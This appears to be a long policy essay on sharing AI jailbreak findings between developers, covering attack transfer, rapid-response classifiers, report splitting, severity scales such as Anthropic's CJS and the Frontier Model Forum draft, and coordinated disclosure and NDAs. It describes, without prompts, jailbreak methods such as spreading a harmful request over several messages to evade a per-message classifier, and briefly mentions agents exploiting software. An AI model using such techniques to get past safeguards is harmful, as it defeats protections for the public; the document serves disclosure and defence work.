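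The transfer results make sharing even less useful between unequal developers. An attack that works on Opus 4.5 will probably work on a much weaker model, but the weaker model's owner may already have hundreds of known holes to close and gain little from hearing of one more. The owner of a strong model also gains little from attacks on weak models, because they seldom work on strong ones. Exchanges look most useful between developers that have both built strong safeguards, since each has few known holes left and the staff to close a new one.

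A company that has invested too little in safeguards may respond better to a public ranking than to another jailbreak prompt. FAR.AI gave the affected companies the unredacted report before publication and left operational details out of the public version, so customers could see which safeguards were weak without learning how to get past them.

### Building a defence from a few examples

The best evidence against the low-value argument comes from research on fixes. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer could block a type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. They gave each defence one or more examples of each of several jailbreak strategies and had a language model write many variations on each example, a step they called jailbreak proliferation. The defences then learned from the variations.

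The most effective defence was a classifier that screened users' inputs. After learning from just one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified attacks unlike the examples by a factor of more than 15. A 50% success rate would fall to about 0.2% in the first case and 3.3% in the second.

An input classifier reads the prompt, so it does not matter which model the prompt originally worked on. A developer could train its own classifier on a competitor's example and block variations that might have worked on its own model. On this evidence, an example can lead directly to a fix, which raises *u*, the chance that the recipient acts on what it learns. A prompt that fails on the recipient's model could also be useful if a close variation would succeed.

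In later work, Timm and colleagues recommend that developers turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template and test future models against it. They also say that FAR.AI's method of combining techniques could produce millions of prompts for improving safeguards.

Google is more pessimistic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report its argument that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, and that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. The two positions are partly about different problems, since a company can block one class of attack quickly and still need years to make a model robust against attacks in general.

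Peng's results also come from a benchmark in which the attackers, unlike real ones, did not respond to the new defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks, which change in response to a defence, easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. An example may therefore protect a developer against one class of attack for a while. A classifier that learns to block it may also refuse some harmless requests.

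If one example is enough to block most of a class of exploits, the fiftieth adds very little. FAR.AI's red-teamer relied heavily on a small set of effective techniques, so many of the 448 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 are probably variations on a few ideas. A developer that received all of them would have to store them securely but might learn only a handful of lessons.

### The comparison with software flaws

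A new safeguard protects every user of a model on its developer's servers, much as a software patch protects everyone who runs the same code. But another developer cannot install that safeguard, because its model has different weights and probably different filters. It has to train and test its own defence.

This makes an exploit less useful to other developers than a software flaw is to users of the affected program. It also means fixing the original model doesn't protect other developers' models. If an exploit works on five companies' models and only one company hears about it, the other four remain open to attack.

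Software research can also help estimate *n*, the chance that the recipient would not soon find out anyway. Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people discover the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws and the programs that exploited them. It estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as web browsers and Android, and found that someone else independently rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year.

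The studies used very different collections of flaws, which may explain much of the gap, but in both, most flaws went a year without a second discovery. Jailbreaks of weakly protected models are much easier to find again. At the rates in FAR.AI's random search, someone would need to try about 16 combinations to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The jailbreak they found might differ from the original, but an attacker could still use it.

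Different people may rarely find the same attack on a well-defended model. In a competition where hundreds of people tried to break the same models, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks. Four of the groups, including the one with the best template, each came from a single participant, and the fifth came from several. The largest group covered 21 of the 41 tasks and nine models. This is weak evidence, because the competition was short and participants had no reason to publish a method that was winning them money.

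### What attackers gain from a leak

The low-value argument is right that attackers can act faster than developers. An attacker can paste a leaked prompt into a chat window immediately, while a developer has to reproduce the problem, change a safeguard and check that the change doesn't block too many legitimate users. The prompt may also give the attacker the model's full capabilities. Earlier research found that jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 study suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

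The extra damage from a leak depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Someone who can find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58 saves little by getting one free, although someone without FAR.AI's tools would save more. A working jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be far more valuable, especially if the attacker wanted something that only those models could do.

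The exploits that would do the most damage if they leaked are often the ones that other developers most need to see. In the Gray Swan data, attacks on the strongest model transferred best to other models, so a leaked copy could work on several companies' models before any of them had a fix. Whether to share such an exploit depends heavily on how securely the developers can exchange it and how quickly each of them will respond. For an ordinary exploit built from public tricks, both the gain from sharing and the damage from a leak are small, and preparing it for exchange may take more work than the gain justifies.

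### Exploits worth sending to other developers

Another developer usually gains little from learning about a specific exploit, because most exploits work on only one model or rely on a technique that anyone could know. The developer gains more if the exploit also works on other models, affects something both developers use, or reveals an unfamiliar class of attack.

A tester can often check whether an exploit transfers by running it on other models, if their owners permit it. Gray Swan had transfer results but divided its data by which model was attacked. It gave each participating company the attacks on that company's own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. Taken literally, this rule means OpenAI would not receive the attacks on Opus 4.5, even though they were among the most likely to work on OpenAI's models. Gray Swan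 did use transfer to decide what to publish. It released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, which gave researchers real examples at little risk to users of closed models.

An AI exploit is more like an ordinary software flaw when it affects a component that several developers share. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free program for recording what software does, affected products from a huge number of companies that had built Log4j into their systems. Several AI developers may likewise adapt the same open-weight model, use the same filter or run their agents on the same software, such as the JFrog software that OpenAI's agents exploited. When the shared component is an open-weight model, nobody can update every copy, but companies that have built products on it can add a filter once they know about the problem.

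An exploit from an unfamiliar class may be worth sending even if it works on only one model so far. The automated search that Zou and colleagues described in 2023 was more important than any string it produced, because it meant attackers no longer had to invent jailbreaks by hand. The team gave OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic its preliminary results before publication. Knowing how the search worked let them test their own models, whereas they would have learned very little from a string that affected only another company's model.

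One way to recognise such cases is to test whether a combination of the 67 known techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit can reproduce the exploit. If so, other developers can probably find it themselves. Otherwise, the exploit may belong to a new class, and even one example could help them start building a defence.

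## Splitting a red-team result into parts and rating its severity

Testers who withhold an exploit from other developers may still have learned things those developers could use. The parts of a red-team report that would most help an attacker are usually of little use to anyone except the company that has to fix the flaw.

Suppose two experienced testers spend 40 hours on a closed model, using ordinary paid accounts, and find a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. It works on 48 of the 60 harmful requests they try. They trace it to a classifier that reads each message separately and so misses a harmful request spread over several messages. The obvious fix is to have the classifier read the whole conversation.

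### Seven parts of one report

| Part | Who can use it | What a leak would do | Widest suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Customers, governments and other developers | Tell attackers that a search would succeed | The public, after the fix |
| Its severity | Anyone deciding how urgently to act | Show attackers which flaws are worth the trouble | A government body before the fix, the public after it |
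| The effort needed to find it | Anyone comparing models' safeguards | Encourage attackers if the figure is low | The public, after the fix |
| The class of weakness | Developers with similar safeguards | Help a skilled attacker to rebuild the jailbreak | Other developers, and the public once most of them have a fix |
| The fix | Developers with similar safeguards | Reveal the weakness to someone who works backwards from it | Other developers, and the public once most of them have it |
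| The exact inputs | The affected developer, to reproduce the flaw and test the repair | Let anyone use the jailbreak until the fix | The affected developer, and a government tester that has to verify the result |
| The harmful outputs | The affected developer and specialists who can judge the danger | Help attackers even after the fix | The affected developer and those specialists |

The outputs may need tighter control than the prompts, because any attack code the model has already written will still work after the developer repairs the classifier and the prompts stop working. If that code exploits an unknown flaw in another company's software, that company needs to see it too.

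Harmless-looking parts can also reveal dangerous ones. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. A notice that a jailbreak took twenty minutes to find and depends on long conversations would give an attacker a good start, even if it contained no prompt. The testers therefore have to consider what a reader could work out by combining everything they release.

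Splitting the report can reverse the earlier result, in which sharing a working exploit with four developers had a downside of 32 and a benefit of only 14. Suppose the developer sends only a description of the class of weakness and the fix. Techniques transfer better than finished prompts, so *a*, the chance that the finding applies, might rise from 0.1 to 0.4. Recipients are more likely to know about a general weakness already, so *n* might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. With *u* still at 0.5 and *H* at 100, the benefit is 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 40.

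Writing an explanation takes longer than copying a prompt, so preparation might count as 6 instead of 2, while the commercial loss stays at 5. But an attacker who obtained the explanation would still have to build a jailbreak from it. If that cuts the chance of misuse from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected damage from a leak falls from 25 to 5. The downsides then total 16, and the gap is +24 instead of −18. These numbers are invented too, and the result would be worse if the explanation were detailed enough for an amateur to follow.

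Official guidance for AI evaluators also varies the detail by audience. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is part of a series by an international network of public testing bodies. It recommends giving the public enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as government institutes more sensitive material under controls, and the model's developer the details of any vulnerabilities.

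The guidance has no separate category for competing developers, who would gain most from learning the class of weakness and the fix. They can share such information under the agreement described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, which covers jailbreaks.

### What readers need to interpret a result

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that testers can publish jailbreak counts without releasing the prompts. But readers who cannot rerun an attack depend on the testers' description of what they did. ISED asks evaluators to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

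The settings should include which safeguards were on, because "the model refused 99% of harmful requests" could describe a model on its own or one behind classifiers and account checks. They should also include what access the testers had. If the developer exempted the testers' accounts from bans, they could make thousands of attempts that would get a criminal's account closed.

More effort can reverse a red-team result. FAR.AI's fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported days later that one existed. A headline saying the model had "no universal jailbreaks" would have misled anyone who didn't know how FAR.AI had searched. A measure of effort is also informative when testers succeed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of an earlier model, GPT-5.5,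 within six hours in April.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once 69% of the time against the Google model and 25% of the time against the OpenAI one. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are not predictions, but they show how much repeated attempts can raise the chance of success.

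CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that a model's performance varies with the prompts, tools, time and expertise of its users. Safe tests also can't fully reproduce a classified network or an advanced laboratory, so even a careful test gives an incomplete measure of real-world risk.

Small samples add more uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. In the invented report, 48 of 60 requests succeeded, which is 80%, with an interval of roughly 68% to 88%. A larger test might therefore show that the jailbreak's success rate is below 75%, FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak.

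ISED also recommends that evaluators explain how they scored the answers and how often people checked the scores. An automated judge can repeatedly make the same mistake, such as misreading a certain kind of refusal, and a larger sample would not correct that.

Evaluators can meet most of these requests without releasing the dangerous material. ISED suggests that instead of publishing a set of questions about weapons, evaluators describe how they made and validated it, perhaps with some synthetic examples. It also recommends holding back a large share of any test set, because developers may otherwise train on the questions, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. But outsiders can't fully repeat a test when its questions are withheld.

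### Results before and after mitigation

FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report both how dangerous a model is without its safeguards and how well it behaves with them. The result without safeguards indicates how bad a successful jailbreak or theft of the model's weights could be. The result with safeguards indicates how likely the model is to refuse, including when someone tries to trick it.

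To illustrate the argument, FAR.AI tested four models that their makers have since replaced. It asked them questions to measure their knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
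| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if they are rated only on knowledge, although GPT-4o complied far more often. o1's refusals were similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would have access to a more knowledgeable model. FAR.AI concluded that o1 appeared safe to offer through OpenAI's servers as long as its weights stayed secure.

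This was a demonstration, not a safety assessment. FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough for the released versions to answer. Its cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance were also arbitrary.

Both figures also help readers judge a safeguard. If a company reported only that a model behind classifiers refused 95% of jailbreaks, a reader could not tell whether the classifiers stopped the attacks or the model would have refused most of them anyway.

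Publishing how a model performs without safeguards can help criminals, who learn which model would be most worth breaking. As a compromise, FAR.AI proposes that a company disclose at least whether the model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. It also wants government institutes to have secure access to models without safeguards, so that somebody outside the company can check. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards is arguably more important than the result with them, since users can remove many of the protections themselves.

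### Anthropic's severity framework

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm the successes could do. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was meant to give developers and governments shared terms for discussing a jailbreak, which they lacked when the US government cut off access to Fable 5.

The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

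- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for help at the level of a domain expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
- *Breadth of capability gain* is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
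- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. SecurityBrief UK describes three steps: a technique that is already public, one that a standard red-teaming effort would find, and one that takes specialist work and that the finder reports in confidence.

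If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. For example, the assessor might raise it if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak could combine with another open flaw, or if the model has found a serious new vulnerability in widely used software. In the last case, even a narrow, unreliable jailbreak could get a high rating.

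Anthropic illustrates capability gain with the Log4j flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same result today would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

The Frontier Model Forum later released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber jailbreaks, and invited comments until December 21, 2026. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Tom's Hardware), the Forum advises against relying on the draft in the meantime. Assessors score each of four components from 0 to 3.

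| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak offers nothing better than existing models or tools | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target and nobody can adapt it | It works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to guide the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
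| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the other two components measure likelihood. The assessor adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts for more than the other components because it also sets a floor and a ceiling on the rating. The ceiling keeps the rating low when a jailbreak offers nothing new, even if anybody can find and use it. The floor presumably stops a very powerful jailbreak from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find.

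Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model produces a better attack. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with zero gain can still be harmful, but the company can deal with it through its usual policies and security ratings.

The draft closely resembles Anthropic's. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware had no confirmation that the company worked on the draft. One difference is how they define the highest capability gain. Anthropic asks how much the jailbreak would help an expert, whereas the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely removes a mediocre model's safeguards could therefore seem to deserve either a 3, because it unlocks everything the model can do, or a 0, because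 existing tools do just as well. The final version should make clear which applies.

### Scoring two jailbreaks

The universal jailbreak at the start of this section can serve as the broad case. Suppose it gives attackers nearly all the capabilities the model would have without safeguards, and works both for finding vulnerabilities and for writing malware. A novice could use it after some practice.

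A hypothetical narrow case is a prompt that gets the same model to write an attack on one kind of office router and nothing else. Free tools do most of the same work, and an expert has to guide the model throughout. A tester with an ordinary account needed three weeks to find the prompt.

| Forum component | Narrow case | Broad case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
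| Ease of deployment | 0 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 12** | **2** | **9** |

The 1s and the 2 are judgement calls, and another assessor might reasonably differ by a point. On Anthropic's scale, the router jailbreak would score 0 for breadth, and 0 for discoverability if the tester kept it confidential. The assessor could still raise its final level if the attack exploited an unknown flaw in a router used by millions of offices.

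If someone posted both jailbreaks on a public forum, ease of discovery would rise to 3 for each, and the totals would become 4 and 11. A rating can therefore go out of date as soon as an exploit leaks. A low score for discovery also assumes that nobody else will find the technique, but an attacker could discover it independently even if the tester's report stays confidential.

Competitors' models also affect the rating. If another company releases a model that is just as good at cyberattacks and has hardly any safeguards, the broad jailbreak's capability gain falls to 0 and it gets the lowest rating, even though the first company has fixed nothing. The lower rating is a fair measure of what the jailbreak adds to the danger. But if several companies have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each could point to the others and give its own jailbreaks the lowest rating.

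Neither scheme has a component for how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which is what a tester needs to know before telling other developers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a programme that pays people for finding AI flaws, does include this:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the outputs)

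In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity, so it scores 6.95 out of 10. If it affected only one vendor and two models, it would score 5.2. The formula does not account for whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. A tester could use one of the 2026 schemes to decide how urgently the affected developer should act, and report transfer separately for everyone else.

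The schemes also don't account for what the model can access. Kumari's *Explained*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not just on the jailbreak technique. The same jailbreak may do little harm in a chatbot but much more in an agent that can open customer records. Both schemes cover only cyber jailbreaks, so testers would need a different scale for jailbreaks that help with biological weapons.

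### Sharing the rating without the exploit

A company can share a jailbreak's rating with many more people than the jailbreak itself. After the fix, the company in the broad case could announce that testers had found a cyber jailbreak, that it scored 3, 3, 2 and 1 on the Forum's components, and that it no longer worked. Customers could use this when choosing a supplier, and competitors would know to ask what class of weakness it exploited. Before the fix, the company could give a government agency the same scores without sending the prompt.

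The separate scores are more informative than the total. A jailbreak that scores 3, 3, 0 and 0 has the same total as one that scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. The first is powerful but very hard to find and use, so the developer may have time for a careful repair. The second is weaker but more likely to spread before the developer can act.

People who haven't seen the exploit have to trust whoever scored it, though, and that will often be the company whose model failed. A low rating could spare the company bad publicity or pressure to restrict access. The company has the most influence over the capability gain score, which depends on a judgement about which existing tools offer comparable help. On Anthropic's scale, lowering that score from 1 to 0 ends the rating process and makes the jailbreak informational. A company could also test few kinds of task and report a narrow scope, or understate the skill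 of the attackers who would use the jailbreak.

Anthropic's rule that an assessor can't lower the provisional level prevents a company from overriding a bad total, but the company can still choose low scores to begin with.

Outside testers have interests too. Someone who hopes for a reward or publicity may overstate a jailbreak's severity, while a firm that depends on developers for work may be reluctant to embarrass them. Gray Swan, which carries out private evaluations for AI companies, states that for its public evaluations it provides the funding, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest (Gray Swan, 2026). ISED recommends this kind of disclosure so that readers can decide whether to seek a second opinion.

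A government institute with the exact inputs could score the jailbreak itself. Where that isn't possible, the developer and the testers could publish separate scores, each listing the tools they used as the baseline for capability gain. If the developer gave the broad jailbreak a 1 and the testers gave it a 3, readers could compare the two baselines without seeing the prompt.

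## Sending an exploit report: channels, confidentiality and deadlines

The two testers with the universal cyber jailbreak have split their report into seven parts and now have to deliver them. Security researchers handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they report privately to whoever can fix the flaw, then publish after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes a process in which people keep asking "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left to tell.

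### The procedure

For a jailbreak of a closed model, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Tell the affected developer. The testers send the exact inputs, the harmful outputs, the model version and the settings over a secure channel, and say whether anyone else knows. This step fails if the company has no channel for jailbreaks or the report reaches the wrong team. The usual sign is an automated reply with nothing after it.
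2. Find out which other models have the flaw. If the developer agrees, the testers can contact other companies themselves, and otherwise they can ask an intermediary to do it. This fails if a confidentiality agreement forbids it, or if everyone assumes that somebody else has done it. The sign is a jailbreak that still works on a competitor's model long after the first company's fix.
3. Inform a government body if the jailbreak is severe enough. A rating and a description of what the jailbreak makes possible will often do. This fails if the developer alone decides what counts as severe. Officials may then hear of the jailbreak from the press, and have to act without knowing how serious it is.
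4. Agree a deadline after which the testers may publish, and the reasons for which either side can move it. This fails if the developer sets the date alone or refuses to set one. The sign is one extension after another with no evidence of work on a fix.
5. Publish the parts that are safe. If the testers publish too much, variants of the jailbreak start to appear in the model's traffic. If they publish too little, customers can't compare suppliers, and other developers may release models with the same weakness.

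The testers may not settle the deadline until the fourth step, but it should run from the first report. Otherwise a developer could gain time by not answering.

### How CERT/CC coordinates a software flaw

A researcher who wants CERT/CC's help fills in a form. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take it on. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time. If they accept, they contact the company that makes the product and plan to publish a notice 45 days after first trying to reach it.

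Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre publishes on that schedule whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing an established standard. It tells vendors its plans, negotiates other dates where necessary, and credits the person who made the report. When a vendor has a history of threatening researchers with lawsuits, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* suggests that a coordinator act as a neutral third party or pass on the report without naming its source.

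Most of this would also work for flaws in AI models. A neutral coordinator can notify several AI developers at once, count the disclosure deadline from first contact and credit the finder, whether the flaw is in a program or in a model's weights.

Publishing an unfixed jailbreak is harder to justify than publishing an unpatched software flaw. A business that learns of a flaw in its software can often switch the software off, but the victims of a jailbroken model can't switch it off, because the danger comes from other people's use of it. If the deadline for a serious jailbreak passed without a fix, the testers could announce that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is and how long the company has known, while withholding the inputs and the class of weakness. The company would still be under pressure to act, and attackers would learn much less.

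Jailbreaks are also harder to verify. A jailbreak may work on 80% of requests one week and on fewer the next, after a change the developer never announced. It can take a specialist to judge whether the model's answers would help anyone build a weapon.

Researchers have been trying to adapt the software disclosure process to machine learning for several years. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, explored what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE IDs, the public identification numbers used for software flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argued that the process had worked well for software but would face new difficulties with machine learning.

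CERT/CC has already coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks. On April 25, 2025, it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two techniques that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. One affected eight services and the other seven. CERT/CC considered both to be of low severity on their own. It had notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, so the companies had between 17 and 50 days to respond before publication.

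The notice does not make clear what the companies did. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but only one of the seven company entries, DeepSeek's, includes a statement. DeepSeek thanked the reporter, called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is among the affected services. CERT/CC notified seven companies, which a report to one developer would not have done, but customers could not learn from the notice which chatbots were now safe.

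### Whether developers accept reports

The most systematic evidence on channels comes from Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. Their sample was the 264 distinct companies on the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on platforms that run bug bounties (programmes that pay people for reporting flaws) and through search engines.

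They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, and about 16% accepted reports without paying for them. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI-related risks. The policies also treated some kinds of AI flaw very differently from others.

| Kind of flaw | How often policies accepted it |
|---|---|
| Conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to data | 90% |
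| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model misjudge them) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

The 36% figure overstates the problem at the leading AI developers, because most companies in the sample build products on AI models or sell data analysis tools. Among companies that provide the models themselves, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in their policies. The low figure for jailbreaks matters more here, since a tester may easily find an address and then learn that the company doesn't want the report.

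A policy that excludes jailbreaks may also leave the tester without legal protection. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. But looking for harmful outputs usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a safe harbour may not clearly cover flaws that the programme excludes. Piao and colleagues examined only written policies, so their study can't show how quickly companies respond or whether they fix what people report.

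Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, among the largest developers in August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI gave an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

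They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger. They can't show that this happened at SpaceXAI, where an understaffed safety team would have produced the same result.

Google thinks jailbreaks take too much long-term work to suit a disclosure programme, so it directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both and found that neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak or promised any action.

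Paying for every variation on a known trick could be very expensive, which is a reason to limit what a programme pays for. Google could still accept a detailed report of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. It already runs a programme for some AI flaws. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), that programme accepts three of the four categories of prompt attack that Google defines.

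### Confidentiality agreements and self-grading

A tester who wants to report a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic has to join a bug bounty and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

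Some secrecy is reasonable until the developer has fixed the jailbreak, but the AI agreements have no end date. Software embargoes usually lasted a few months, and researchers could still privately tell other affected companies during that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether participants may report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model has the same flaw. The agreements can therefore block the second, third and fifth steps of the procedure. Attacks that beat well-defended models tend to transfer best, so the agreements may block reports of the exploits that other developers most need to hear about.

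Strict terms may also drive testers away. When OpenAI opened a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected that they would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their work. Forum comments are weak evidence of what skilled testers do, but Anthropic has written that without legitimate channels that pay well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

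Anthropic has since shown that a developer can run a reporting programme on looser terms. After the US government cut off access to Fable 5, the company opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. The programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from Anthropic's weapons programme to outside pressure, not to the severity of the risk. They may be right, but stricter terms for weapons reports also make sense for safety, because instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them.

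Their proposed NDA would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. It would also explicitly allow researchers to inform governments and any other developer whose models have the same flaw.

They also complain that developers grade the reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and have an obvious interest in low ratings. Gleave writes that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most major companies, finds that they listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the case would count in published statistics. The Frontier Model Forum's draft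 rating scale, which Tom's Hardware describes as an attempt to set a standard across companies, could supply common criteria, but somebody would still have to apply them.

Both authors have a stake in these proposals. Barton-Cooper finds universal jailbreaks and would benefit from better pay, credit and treatment for people who find them. FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and for the EU AI Office, and might expect to assess submissions under the proposed system. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the authors' guesses at companies' motives. Their case against the NDAs requires much less trust, because it is based on the companies' own terms.

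### Whether reports reach other developers

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from AI developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers in this group tried early versions of a new reporting tool on real flaws they had found.

The 12 systems differed in almost every respect. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight provided for coordination with other organisations. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, although developers said they needed both. Hardly any asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said this helped them decide which reports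 to handle first.

Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that AI developers make reports public or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They think competition is part of the reason. A researcher who wants to warn several companies may therefore have to submit a separate report to each.

The finding doesn't prove that developers never share reports, because the survey compared public forms and policies, which wouldn't reveal a confidential exchange. Three of the eight systems that provide for coordination belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so those companies may pass on some reports without saying so.

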